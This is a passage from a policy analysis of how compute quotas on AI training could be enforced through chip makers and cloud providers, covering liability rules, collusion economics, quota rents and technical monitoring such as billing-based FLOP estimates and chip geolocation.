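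At October's prices, a reseller that bought 100 servers for $60 million could sell them for $280 million and gain $220 million. The maximum civil fine on a $280 million sale is $560 million, which would deter the reseller if the chance of detection were at least 39%. But this assumes the state can prove the Chinese sale price. If it could prove only the original $60 million purchase, the maximum fine would be $120 million, and the reseller would still gain $100 million even if it were certain to be caught.

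Landes and Posner assume in their model that raising a fine above the offender's resources adds no deterrence, because nobody can collect the excess. If a small trading company has moved its profits abroad and has only $20 million left to seize, F is $20 million, whatever the statute allows. The threat of prison remains, but only for people the authorities can identify and arrest.

This strengthens the case for placing liability on the designer or server maker that sold to the reseller. The large company is much easier to deter than the reseller, provided the law can hold it responsible for what the reseller does after the sale. It receives the ordinary price without the smuggler's premium, it has assets to pay a fine, and in a shortage it can sell to someone else.

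### Strict liability, negligence and knowledge

The law could hold a supplier liable in three ways. Under strict liability, the supplier is liable whenever its product contributes to a violation, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it is liable only if it failed to carry out the checks the law required. Under a knowledge-based rule, it is liable only if it knew about the violation.

Suppose a cloud provider has 100 large customers and earns $10 million from each. Five of them intend to exceed their quotas, and the provider could not replace them. Checking all 100 customers costs $10 million and would expose four of the five. The fine is $100 million per violating customer and the state has a 20% chance of detecting each violation, so the expected fine is $20 million. The table shows what the provider earns from the five violators after the expected fines and the cost of checks.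 (The numbers are again invented.)

| Rule | Provider does not check | Provider checks and refuses the four it finds | Effect of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −$50 million | −$20 million | +$30 million |
| Negligence | −$50 million | $0 | +$50 million |
| Knowledge | +$50 million | $0 | −$50 million |

Under the knowledge-based rule, the provider does best by learning nothing. It keeps all five customers and faces no liability for any of them. If it checked, it would have to either give up $40 million of profit or keep serving four customers while holding evidence of its guilt in its files.

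US export law has a clause of this kind, which bars a person from selling or servicing an item "with knowledge that a violation" has occurred or is about to occur. Other clauses in the same statute do not mention knowledge, so ignorance does not always excuse a supplier. Legislators and regulators can also treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, or presume knowledge in defined cases, as the US Commerce Department does in its Remote Access Rule of November 2026 on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The state then has less to prove about what the supplier's managers knew.

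Negligence gives the provider the strongest reason to carry out the required checks, but no reason to do more. Suppose a further check, costing $5 million, would expose the fifth violator. Under strict liability the provider would pay for it, because the check and the loss of that customer's $10 million of profit would together cost less than the $20 million expected fine. Under negligence it would not, because it has already met the standard and can keep the customer without risking a fine. The regulator would have to know about the further check and require it, which is a serious weakness if, as Egan and Heim warned, the regulator understands the technology less well than the suppliers do.

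Strict liability lets the supplier choose its checks, but also makes it pay for violations it had no practical way to discover, such as a run split among several providers. Partnoy (2001) proposed a compromise for securities fraud in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*. Gatekeepers would be strictly liable for the damages a company paid, even if they had been diligent, but could agree with the company to limit their liability to a disclosed percentage of those damages. A cloud provider could similarly bear a stated share of any fine on its customer. The law would have to set a minimum share, because the provider and the customer would both prefer a low one.

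### Refused customers and useless reports

Raising the fine F makes the compliance condition easier to satisfy. But a supplier can also protect itself from a high fine by treating lawful customers badly, so the highest possible F may not be best.

*Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) argues that gatekeepers will raise prices to cover their expected liability. If they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, everyone pays the increase, and the honest clients may be the first to leave. The provider in the example above expects $100 million in fines if it does no checks, which adds $1 million to each bill if it has 100 customers. If 40 lawful customers go elsewhere, the surcharge for the remaining 60 rises to about $1.7 million. A developer that intends to break the rules stays as long as the extra computing power is worth more to it than the surcharge. Hamdani also recognises that liability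 encourages monitoring, which can prevent this outcome by separating honest clients from dishonest ones.

The provider could instead refuse anyone who looks risky. With an expected fine of $20 million per violator and $10 million of profit per customer, it would turn away a customer only if it thought a violation more likely than not. If the fine rose to $1 billion, the expected fine per violator would be $200 million, and the provider would refuse anyone whose chance of violating exceeded 5%. About 19 in 20 customers just above that threshold would be lawful. New companies and companies with complicated foreign ownership would probably suffer most, because they are the hardest to check.

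High fines can damage reporting as well. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models banks that must report suspected money laundering. The bank pays to monitor a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is illegal, and pays again if it files a report. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it successfully prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, but does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

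Takáts finds that the fine has to fall within a range. If it is too low, the bank does not monitor. If it is too high, the bank reports everything, because even a transaction that looks innocent might turn out to be illegal.

His formulas can be applied to a cloud provider with 1,000 orders, 100 of them violations, and a signal that is right 90% of the time. If the provider reports only the suspicious orders, it files 180 reports, of which 90 concern real violations. Investigators might then uncover the truth in 82% of reported cases and 2% of unreported ones (the ratio between these rates follows from the model), which would catch 74 of the 100 violators. If the provider reports all 1,000 orders, the government can't tell from the reports which orders are suspicious. Its best response is to investigate every order with the same 16% chance of success, which catches only 16 violators, as many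 as if the provider had reported nothing.

If monitoring costs $2,000 per order and a report costs $1,000, fines between about $1.2 million and $4.1 million make the provider monitor orders without reporting all of them. Above $4.1 million, the provider reports everything. If monitoring costs $10,000, no fine works, because any fine high enough to make the provider monitor also makes it report every order. Takáts proposes charging the provider a fee for each report. Here, a fee of about $400 would be enough for some level of fine to work.

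He also finds that the fine should be lower when the crime is more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder, which already raises the bank's chance of paying the fine. On this model, advocates of compute quotas, who expect a violation to be extremely harmful, should put their effort into investigation rather than into setting the highest possible fines.

However, the model leaves out the supplier's main motive, which is to keep its customers. Takáts sets the bank's profit on the transaction at zero and treats the bank as an honest informant. A supplier may expect to lose a customer by reporting it. This added cost discourages needless reports, but it also raises the fine needed to make the supplier report at all. The evidence from banks is mixed too. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction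 reporting*, found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports.

How much this matters for a quota depends on the kind of report. Takáts distinguishes reports based on suspicion from those that follow a fixed rule, such as the report US banks file for every cash transaction above $10,000. A cloud provider could likewise report every customer who uses more than a set number of chip-hours. The provider wouldn't have to make any judgments, and the regulator could check whether it had filed the reports. But customers can avoid a fixed rule by splitting their orders, as money launderers split cash deposits. To catch them, the provider has to report suspicions, such as that two accounts belong to the same developer. A low cap would require many more of these judgments because it would cover many more customers.

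### Bonds, licences and whistleblowers

A bond would deal with resellers that cannot pay. The reseller would deposit money before receiving the chips and lose it if the state found a violation. At October's prices, with a 20% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $11 million per server, more than 18 times the server's price, to outweigh the $2.2 million gain. Few resellers could provide that much, so the requirement would in effect restrict the trade to large companies and those that an insurer had checked and agreed to guarantee. This might be reasonable, but it would also exclude honest small resellers.

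A bond adds less for a large supplier, which can already pay the fine, but the fine may be too small to deter it. In the 1,000-server example with no other buyer, a 20% chance of detection would require a total penalty of $2.1 billion, which is $900 million more than the maximum civil fine. A forfeitable deposit of $900 million would make up the difference, and the supplier could earn interest on it.

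Losing a licence could be a far larger penalty. The Commerce Department can already bar a company from any transaction covered by the export regulations for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. It can also issue a temporary order, usually for 180 days, to stop an imminent or continuing violation. According to BIS, other companies may not take part in export transactions with anyone under such an order. A ban on all of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter would cost it about $80 billion of gross profit, 190 times the profit on the 1,000 servers.

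But a penalty of this size deters only if the supplier believes the government would use it. A government that stopped Nvidia's sales would also cut off every lawful developer that depended on its chips. If Nvidia expected a one-quarter ban for only 1% of the violations the government detected, L would be $800 million, and the required chance of detection would fall from 35% to 21%. A narrower sanction, such as a ban on selling one product or serving one group of customers, would cost Nvidia less but might be easier to believe.

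The threat works best against companies valuable enough to fear closure but small enough for the government to close, such as a server maker or a neocloud. It is weak against a reseller that can start again under another name. To prevent this, the export statute allows the Commerce Department, after a conviction, to extend a ban to people connected with the offender through ownership, control or a position of responsibility, but investigators still have to find the connection.

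Whistleblower rewards raise p instead. *Money laundering and whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) proposes them for severe and persistent failures by banks, funded by fines and recovered assets. A large supplier could struggle to hide a violation from its own sales staff, engineers and accountants. A reward of 10% of a $1.2 billion fine would give one of them $120 million, far more than most employees could earn by staying silent. The customer would also find it expensive to outbid, though side payments and shared ownership can complicate that calculation.

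An insider can testify to what managers knew, which is particularly useful under a knowledge-based rule. But rewards for insiders may also attract weak or false claims because, as Landes and Posner argued, a high fine encourages private enforcers to spend too much effort pursuing it. Becker and Stigler's requirement that unsuccessful enforcers pay the defendant's costs would discourage such claims, but it would also deter employees with good evidence and little money. A regulator could avoid both problems by screening tips before opening a case.

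Rewards are less promising against smugglers. A small trading company has fewer people who might come forward, and if the state cannot collect its fine, it needs another way to fund the reward. The Insider notes that Chinese law does not forbid the sale of the restricted chips, so a trader in Shenzhen who reported a supplier to Washington would give up a business that is legal where he works.

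## Economic theory: collusion, competition and profits from scarcity

The compliance condition assumes that the customer offers the supplier only the ordinary price. But a developer may gain far more from a forbidden training run than the supplier earns by selling the chip-hours, and it can share that gain with the supplier in return for silence, which economists call collusion.

### The state, the supplier and the developer

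*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, journal version 1986) describes organisations with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes how well the agent does it, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. Under a compute quota, the state would be the principal, the supplier the supervisor and the developer the agent.

If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the agent, it can pay the supervisor a flat wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. Hidden payments can give the supervisor a reason to lie. In Tirole's example, a production engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal would like to pay less when the engineer finds many faults. But the engineer and the worker do best if they choose the report that brings them the most money in total and split the gain. The engineer therefore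 under-reports the faults, and the principal learns nothing, however much it pays.

The failure is this complete only because the principal has no other evidence of quality. Tirole notes that if the principal could observe some result that depends on quality, it could tie the engineer's pay to that result. Similarly, a state could compare a cloud provider's reports with the data centre's electricity use or with chip deliveries.

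Companies that collude can secretly trade favours instead of money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told their superiors little. Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions hold together. Suppliers and developers sign long contracts, such as Oracle's five-year agreement with OpenAI, so one company can return a favour years later.

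A supplier can collude more easily than Tirole's engineer. An engineer who took money from a worker would have to explain the payment, but a cloud provider already bills its customers every month. A developer could reward the provider by paying a slightly higher price on next year's lawful order, which would look like ordinary business.

### When silence pays

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, worked out when an offender and an enforcer can agree on a bribe. Their condition can be adapted to a quota, where

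- V is what the developer loses if the supplier reports the run;
- R is the supplier's reward for reporting, less any profit it loses by doing so;
- q is the chance that the state discovers the deal;
- D and S are what the developer and the supplier lose if the state discovers it;
- b is the payment for silence, which the state reverses on discovery.

The developer prefers to pay if (1 − q)b + qD < V. The supplier prefers to accept if (1 − q)b − qS > R. Some payment satisfies both when

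q(D + S) < V − R

The left side is the penalty the two companies can expect for colluding, and the right side is what they save together by staying silent.

Suppose a report would cost the developer the $10 billion it expects to gain from a forbidden run. The state has a 20% chance of discovering the deal, in which case the developer loses $20 billion and the supplier $5 billion. The supplier receives no reward for reporting. The expected penalties come to $5 billion, half of what silence saves, so any payment between $1.25 billion and $7.5 billion leaves both companies better off. (These figures, like those in the later examples, are invented.)

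The state could prevent the deal by raising the chance of discovery to 40%, by doubling the combined penalties to $50 billion, or by paying the supplier a $5 billion reward for reporting it. If reporting also cost the supplier $1 billion in future profit from that customer, the reward would have to be $6 billion.

A reward of this size may be hard to fund. Mishra and Mookherjee observe in *Controlling Collusion and Extortion* that rewards eliminate under-reporting completely only if inspectors receive the whole fine. Under a quota, even the whole fine might be too little. The developer in the example loses $10 billion because the state stops its run, and the state collects none of that money.

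Large rewards also encourage false reports. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an enforcer can accuse an innocent person to collect the reward, or demand money not to. With a $5 billion reward and a $5 billion penalty for false reports, a dishonest supplier would gain by accusing lawful customers unless the state exposed at least half of its false reports. A cloud provider would find it hard to invent chip-hours that its billing records do not show, but it could more easily claim that two customers were secretly the same developer.

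Mishra and Mookherjee suggest adjusting the fines on offenders instead, so that a company's fines and bribes add up to the penalty the state intended. The bribes would continue, but the deterrent would be as strong as planned. This might suit a pollution tax, but it is less suitable for a strict cap on training because the state would still not know which runs had taken place.

### Penalties that raise the bribe

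A heavier penalty may not stop an enforcer from taking bribes. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and can take a bribe to under-report it. *VI. Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013) explains the result: a small increase in the inspector's reward or penalty may only raise the bribe, and it takes a large increase to make the inspector demand more than the factory will pay.

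The same is true in the example above. If the penalty on the supplier rises from $5 billion to $10 billion, the smallest payment the supplier will accept rises from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and the developer still gains by paying. The deal becomes unprofitable only when the supplier's penalty reaches $30 billion.

Mookherjee and Png also find that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. One likely reason is that bribes reward the inspector for finding violations, so a penalty that makes bribes less profitable can reduce how hard the inspector looks. They still conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

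Raising the penalty on the developer can also be counterproductive. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor to check a manager. A harsher punishment for the manager increases the bribe the manager may offer, and therefore the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Suppose the state adds a $5 billion fine for exceeding the quota, which the developer would pay whether the supplier reported the run or the state discovered the deal. V rises to $15 billion and D to $25 billion, and the reward that would prevent collusion rises from $5 billion to $9 billion. A state that wants severe fines for developers would therefore have to spend more on keeping suppliers honest, or reserve the extra severity for developers that conceal a run.

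### A second, independent monitor

Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing in their model but may collude, with external auditors, who are honest but expensive. They show that it may be best to rely on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random.

Under a quota, the cloud provider would report on all its large customers and government inspectors would audit a few of them. If inspectors audited a random quarter of large customers and caught every violation by those they audited, the chance of discovery in the example would rise from 20% to 40%, just enough to prevent the deal. The provider's reports would still be useful, because the government would not have to audit the other three-quarters.

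However, the government has to keep auditing. If it believes everyone is complying, it can save money by cancelling the audits, and companies that expect this can collude safely. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that when a principal (here, the government) cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be useless to it, even if the penalties for fraud are severe. They see this as an argument for independent external auditors.

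Some suppliers may be honest without any reward, but the state does not know which ones. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that a reward large enough to deter dishonest auditors also goes to honest ones. If the reward costs too much, the principal may do better to tolerate some collusion. A state that feared a catastrophe from a single forbidden run could hardly accept any.

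Collusion can also happen before the supervisor has anything to report. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) consider an agent that pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A developer might similarly insist on a contract that bars the cloud provider from examining its workloads or comparing its accounts with those of other customers. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Monitoring chip-hours probably meets that test, but checking for hidden links between customers may not, so the state would have to require those checks explicitly.

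### Ownership in place of a bribe

A supplier that owns part of a developer may not need a bribe to allow a forbidden run. If it owns 25% of a developer that gains $10 billion from the run, its share of the gain is $2.5 billion, without any payment from the developer. Investigators looking for a suspicious payment would find only shares that the supplier had bought openly, perhaps years earlier.

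The supplier also bears a quarter of the developer's losses if the state discovers the run. In the example, this reduces the expected value of staying silent from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion, which is still more than the supplier's own expected penalty of $1 billion. Silence would be worth more than the penalty for any stake above one-sixth.

If the state raised the supplier's penalty to $7.5 billion, a 25% stake alone would no longer make silence worthwhile. But the developer could add a payment, and the penalty needed to prevent that is still $30 billion, because ownership does not increase what the two companies can gain together. Ownership does, however, give the supplier a reason to stay silent without a secret agreement. Managers who would never negotiate a bribe might still avoid looking closely at a customer their company had invested in. Several large suppliers already hold stakes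 in developers, as described above.

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud providers to act as intermediaries partly because AI companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable. If a provider owns much of its customer, the state is again relying on something close to self-reporting. Heim and colleagues also suggested outside scrutiny and limits on partnerships, which could be developed into several kinds of rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

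One rule would limit the stake a supplier may hold in any developer it monitors. The limit would need to be stricter where the state enforces the quota less well. If the chance of discovery in the example fell from 20% to 10%, a supplier would profit from staying silent once its stake reached about 6%, rather than about 17%. The limit would also have to cover options and convertible loans, since these can rise in value with the developer, as shares do.

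Another rule would let the supplier keep its stake but take away its role as monitor. An auditor chosen and paid by the state would read the billing records of every customer in which the provider had a financial interest. Regular rotation of auditors would make it harder for them to form the long relationships that worried Tirole. (Field experiments discussed below test whether independent payment makes inspectors more honest.)

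A limit on stakes would also cut off capital that developers use to buy computing power. State-paid auditors would avoid that problem, but the state would need enough qualified people.

### Competition in laxity

Deterring a provider takes a larger penalty when the provider could lose a whole account to a more lenient competitor. Suppose a cloud provider earns $1 billion of profit a year from a developer's lawful orders. The developer wants to buy more than its quota allows, which would earn the provider another $100 million of profit. The provider expects a $300 million penalty if it sells the excess.

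If the developer cannot buy from anyone else, refusing the sale costs the provider $100 million, and the penalty is large enough to deter it from selling. If the developer would move its whole account to a lenient competitor, refusing costs $1.1 billion, and the same penalty is too small to deter the provider.

The $300 million penalty is enough if providers all expect each other to be strict, because a refused customer then cannot profitably move. It is too small if each provider expects at least one competitor to be lenient. A regulator might therefore achieve more by bringing well-publicised cases early, to convince providers that their competitors will also refuse, than by spreading the same number of cases over many years.

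In many markets a reputation for strictness attracts customers, but a developer that wants to exceed its compute quota looks for a lenient provider. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled AI users, AI companies and regulators that copy whichever behaviour brings the best results. Without further incentives, regulators always did better not to enforce the rules, however harshly the law punished the companies. If enforcement did not cost too much, it became worthwhile when users could see each regulator's record and avoided AI systems overseen by a lax one. The users in this model want protection from unsafe AI, whereas a developer trying to exceed its quota could use a public record of each provider's strictness to find a lenient one.

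Alalawi and colleagues also tried rewarding regulators that catch violators. This can make enforcement worthwhile, but regulators earn less from it as more companies comply, because there are fewer violators to catch.

The competitor may also be in another country. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to places with weaker oversight unless several governments adopt the scheme. A national regulator can fine a lenient provider at home but may be unable to fine one abroad.

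A dominant supplier has other advantages as an enforcer. It sees more of each developer's orders, so a developer cannot easily split a run among several suppliers. It also has more future profit to lose if the state withdraws its licence. But customers pay higher prices and may get less innovation. The state would also come to depend on one company for both chips and information, which would further weaken any threat to close it.

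A shared register could give competing suppliers some of the same advantages. Each provider would have to check a customer's remaining quota before filling an order and record what it sold. This would prevent a developer from using its full quota at several providers, and no provider could claim it didn't know the quota had been used up. A provider could still leave a sale out of the register.

### Limits on sales and limits on use

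The earlier estimate of what a cap on total sales would cost Nvidia assumed constant chip prices. But a limit on sales makes chips scarce and raises their price. A limit on use, such as a cap on training runs, tends to lower the price because developers need fewer chips.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant e and a quota cuts sales by 20%, the new price is the old one multiplied by 0.8^(−1/e). The new revenue is this price times 80% of the old quantity. The last column of the table assumes that production costs are a quarter of the original revenue, close to Nvidia's current share, and fall in proportion to output.

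| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in revenue | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | +25% | +40% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | +7% |
| 2 | +12% | −11% | −7% |

On these assumptions, suppliers as a group profit from the quota if the elasticity is below about 1.3. Developers with plenty of money and no substitute for the chips might keep buying at much higher prices, which would mean a low elasticity. The elasticity would be higher if developers could switch to smaller models or more efficient software.

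A single supplier that already charged the most profitable price would gain nothing from the quota, because it could have sold fewer chips at a higher price without one. Competing suppliers cannot raise prices individually without losing sales to each other, so the quota could benefit them as a cartel would, by restricting their combined supply and raising prices. Nvidia is somewhere between these cases. It dominates the market, but buyers have been waiting for chips at its current prices, which suggests that it could charge more. A government limit might give it an excuse to do so.

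A use quota hurts suppliers at any elasticity of demand. Suppose it reduces the number of chips that customers want at each price by 20%, and suppliers have already made the chips. To sell them all, suppliers would have to cut the price by 36% if the elasticity were 0.5, or by 11% if it were 2. The low elasticity that makes a sales quota profitable therefore makes a use quota more expensive for suppliers. They would lose less if the use quota applied to only a few developers, because other customers could buy some of the chips.

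Suppliers therefore have reason to prefer a limit on sales to a limit on use.

### Who keeps the quota rent

Quota rent is the extra profit created by scarcity. Suppose suppliers sell 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, and a quota reduces this to 8 million. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, buyers would pay $46,875 per chip. If suppliers would still accept $30,000, the rent is $16,875 per chip, or $135 billion a year. The state decides who receives it by choosing how to distribute the right to sell or buy.

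| Method | Who keeps the $135 billion | Suppliers' revenue after any permit or tax payments |
|---|---|---|
| Free permits to suppliers | Suppliers | $375 billion |
| Free permits to developers | Developers | $240 billion |
| Auction of permits | The state | $240 billion |
| Tax of $16,875 per chip | The state | $240 billion |

Before the quota, suppliers' revenue was $300 billion. They would therefore gain from free permits and lose from the other three methods, even though each allows the same number of chips. (Producers of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, received a windfall of this kind, which the case histories below describe.)

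The figures assume that suppliers compete. If one company dominated the market, it could raise its price to developers that held free permits and take much of their rent. It might also bid low in an auction with few other bidders. A tax has a separate weakness, because it sets the price and leaves the quantity to buyers. If demand exceeded the state's forecast, developers would pay the tax and buy more than 8 million chips. A firm limit would require combining the tax with permits.

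### Why suppliers would still cheat

Suppliers given free permits would profit from the quota, but each would profit still more by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it. Free permits would therefore not solve the enforcement problem.

Suppose four suppliers each have permits for 2 million chips, which cost $15,000 each to make. One of them secretly sells another 100,000. Total sales rise from 8 million to 8.1 million chips, and the price falls by about $1,150 per chip. The cheating supplier gains about $770 million after production costs, while its three competitors lose about $6.9 billion between them. Every member of a cartel has the same incentive to cheat, so cartels need a way to detect and punish members that sell too much.

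Competitors lose money when a supplier cheats on a sales quota, so they have a strong reason to report it. This is an advantage over a use quota, under which companies that compete through lax enforcement may prefer to copy a lenient competitor. But an unexplained fall in price is weak evidence of cheating, and a supplier that was also cheating would not want an investigation.

The state can also make the permits conditional on good behaviour. Permits for 2 million chips are worth about $34 billion a year to each supplier in the example. A 20% chance of losing one year's permits would cost a supplier $6.8 billion on average, far more than the $770 million it could gain. The permits work like the extra pay that Becker and Stigler proposed for enforcers, except that chip buyers fund it.

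The state can also threaten to confiscate a supplier's permits more easily than it can threaten to close the company, because it can give the permits to competitors and keep the total supply of chips the same. This works only if the competitors have the factory capacity to make the additional chips. Auctioning the permits would remove much of the deterrent, because suppliers that had paid full value for them would have less future profit to lose.

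### Predictions that evidence could refute

Few of the predictions require a compute quota to test. Evidence from other industries and from export controls would count against the theory if it showed any of the following:

- **Payment makes no difference.** Inspectors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect report as many violations as independent inspectors do, when both examine similar companies.
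- **Ownership makes no difference.** Suppliers refuse or report customers in which they hold large stakes as often as comparable customers in which they hold none.
- **Competition does not reward leniency.** Strict suppliers keep their customers even when a more lenient supplier offers the same product at a similar price.
- **Scarcity does not enrich producers.** Output limits with free permits leave producers' profits unchanged or lower, even where demand is inelastic and producers compete.
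- **Shared profits prevent cheating.** Producers that gain as a group from a limit rarely exceed their own shares, even when detection is unlikely.

A low number of reported violations cannot answer any of these questions, because both honest suppliers with lawful customers and suppliers that collude successfully would report very few. A test needs a measure that the supplier does not control, such as a repeat inspection or a count of chips found where the law forbids them.

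## Technical studies: what suppliers can measure

The compliance condition takes the chance of detection as given. When the state gets its information from a supplier, that chance depends on how much the supplier can measure and how much it passes on. Suppose a cloud provider's records would expose 90% of violations, and the provider reports half of those. The state then learns of 45% of violations, and a heavier penalty could raise this to 90% by making the provider report everything. If the records would expose only 20%, a penalty could not raise the figure above 20% unless it also led the provider to collect better data. (These percentages are invented.)

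### From billing records to FLOP

A cloud provider can start from its own invoices, which customers can hardly falsify. Say a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. The provider can estimate the compute in three steps:

1. **Find the ceiling.** Multiply the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The customer could have performed at most about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
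2. **Assume a rate of use.** At 40% of peak, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50%, it is 5.2 × 10²⁵.
3. **Replace the assumption with measurements.** Counters on the chips record how many instructions they have executed. Memory traffic, data passing between machines and power consumption provide further evidence.

Heim and colleagues call the result of the first two steps a theoretical estimate and the result of the third an empirical one. A supplier could not tell from the theoretical estimate whether the customer had complied with a cap of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the answer depends on the assumed rate of use. The invoice alone would be enough to show compliance with a cap of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

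The ceiling also depends on how precisely the chip represents each number. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which the usual peak figure assumes. An invoice does not show which the customer used. A quota would have to specify how to count operations at each precision.

A provider that cannot read the chips' counters can use power readings to estimate the work done, but power does not rise in proportion to that work, so the provider has to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study that measures how often providers using power monitoring mistake other work for AI training.

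Suppliers can also use the network layout to judge whether the chips were used for a single training run. If fast links join all 20,000 chips, they could have worked on one model. If the chips sit in four groups with slow links between them, a single run is less likely but still possible.

Even an exact count of a customer's compute use includes everything the customer ran, so the provider has to work out what the chips were doing to find how much went into one training run.

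### Training or inference

Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that none of the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice counts inference, the running of a finished model. A training quota modelled on these thresholds would give customers a reason to describe their training as inference, and a provider that wanted the sale would have a reason to accept that description.

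Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to be fairly easy to recognise. A frontier run in 2024 would use tens of thousands of chips at a nearly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between the chips and little traffic to or from the internet. Inference for the public tends to follow users' demand through the day and needs a steady flow of requests and answers. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial cloud providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected this sort of data to improve their service.

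The figure writers usually quote for the accuracy of automatic classifiers is 95%, but the study behind it did not test whether a classifier could separate training from inference. In that 2022 study, Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers to tell ten kinds of model architecture apart, using a public dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Ansari's paper on hardware nevertheless describes the result as 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training". Other researchers have reached similar accuracy on different kinds of high-performance computing, some of them from power readings alone.

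Heim and colleagues give reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre. Researchers mostly produced the test data by running the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. According to Ansari, no one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Ansari rates them as ready for use only where customers cooperate.

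A 5% error rate would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as inference, and 20 of them are really training. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 jobs that really are inference. Nearly three-quarters of its 68 alarms would be false. The provider could not reasonably cut off a customer, or report one to a regulator, without further checks. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare the purpose of each large job, that the provider compare this with the classifier's result, and that staff investigate the uncertain cases.

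Some work is hard to classify even with good data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so the chips alternate between running the model and changing it. Much of the computing resembles inference, although its purpose is training. Lawmakers would have to decide which part counts before a better classifier could resolve this.

### What customer confidentiality prevents

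Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code or data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or they need access to keep the machines working. Developers have good reason to insist on this because several of the largest providers compete with them.

A provider can see that a customer ran a large job in March and another in June, but not whether the second job continued training the same model. It can therefore measure a customer's use of compute much better than the compute that went into one model, and a cap on training would limit the latter. It also cannot check what data the customer used or whether they tested the model for dangerous abilities.

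Confidential computing may eventually narrow this gap. The chip runs the customer's work in a sealed area that the provider cannot read, and issues a signed statement about it, for example that a run stayed below a certain amount of compute. Heim and colleagues regarded this as unproven for training runs, which use thousands of chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025), the versions then available on AI chips did not support jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

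Confidentiality would be no excuse, however, for failing to notice from the invoices that a customer had rented three times its allowance.

### Totals that no supplier holds

Suppose the law caps each training run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer splits one run equally across two cloud providers and its own data centre, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. The run totals 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the cap, but each provider's records show a customer at only 40% of it, so even honest providers would have no violation to report.

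A shared register would show the total, but not whether the developer had broken the rule. The developer might have trained three separate models of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which the cap allows. Investigators would have to find out whether it had used all three sites to train one model. Providers meter the data that enters and leaves their clusters, which gives some evidence, and they could ask the developer to account for its use. A cap on holdings is much easier to check with a register, because compliance depends only on the total.

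Heim and colleagues want providers to record how fast each customer uses compute as well as how much it has used in total. A customer that rents enough chips to reach the cap within a few months deserves attention even if it leaves before then, since it may finish the run elsewhere.

The register would also have to avoid counting the same chips twice. If a neocloud rents chips to Microsoft, which rents them to a developer, the neocloud and Microsoft will both record the same chip-hours. Listing the serial number of every chip would solve this. Matching customers is harder, because one developer may appear under the names of several subsidiaries.

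Privately owned data centres would still report on themselves. Ansari observes that the compute rules of the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. The chip maker is the only supplier that might be able to check the figures from privately owned sites.

### Locating chips by network delay

A chip maker can find out where a chip is after the sale by measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

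To check where a chip is, a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km, because light can travel at most 3,000 km in that time, there and back. Signals move more slowly in optical fibre, so the true limit is nearer 1,000 km. Using several servers can narrow the area down. Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

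The method is already in limited use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026), Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from network delay and other data. Ansari rates such software as a near-term option for governments but thinks versions with strong tamper protection still need research.

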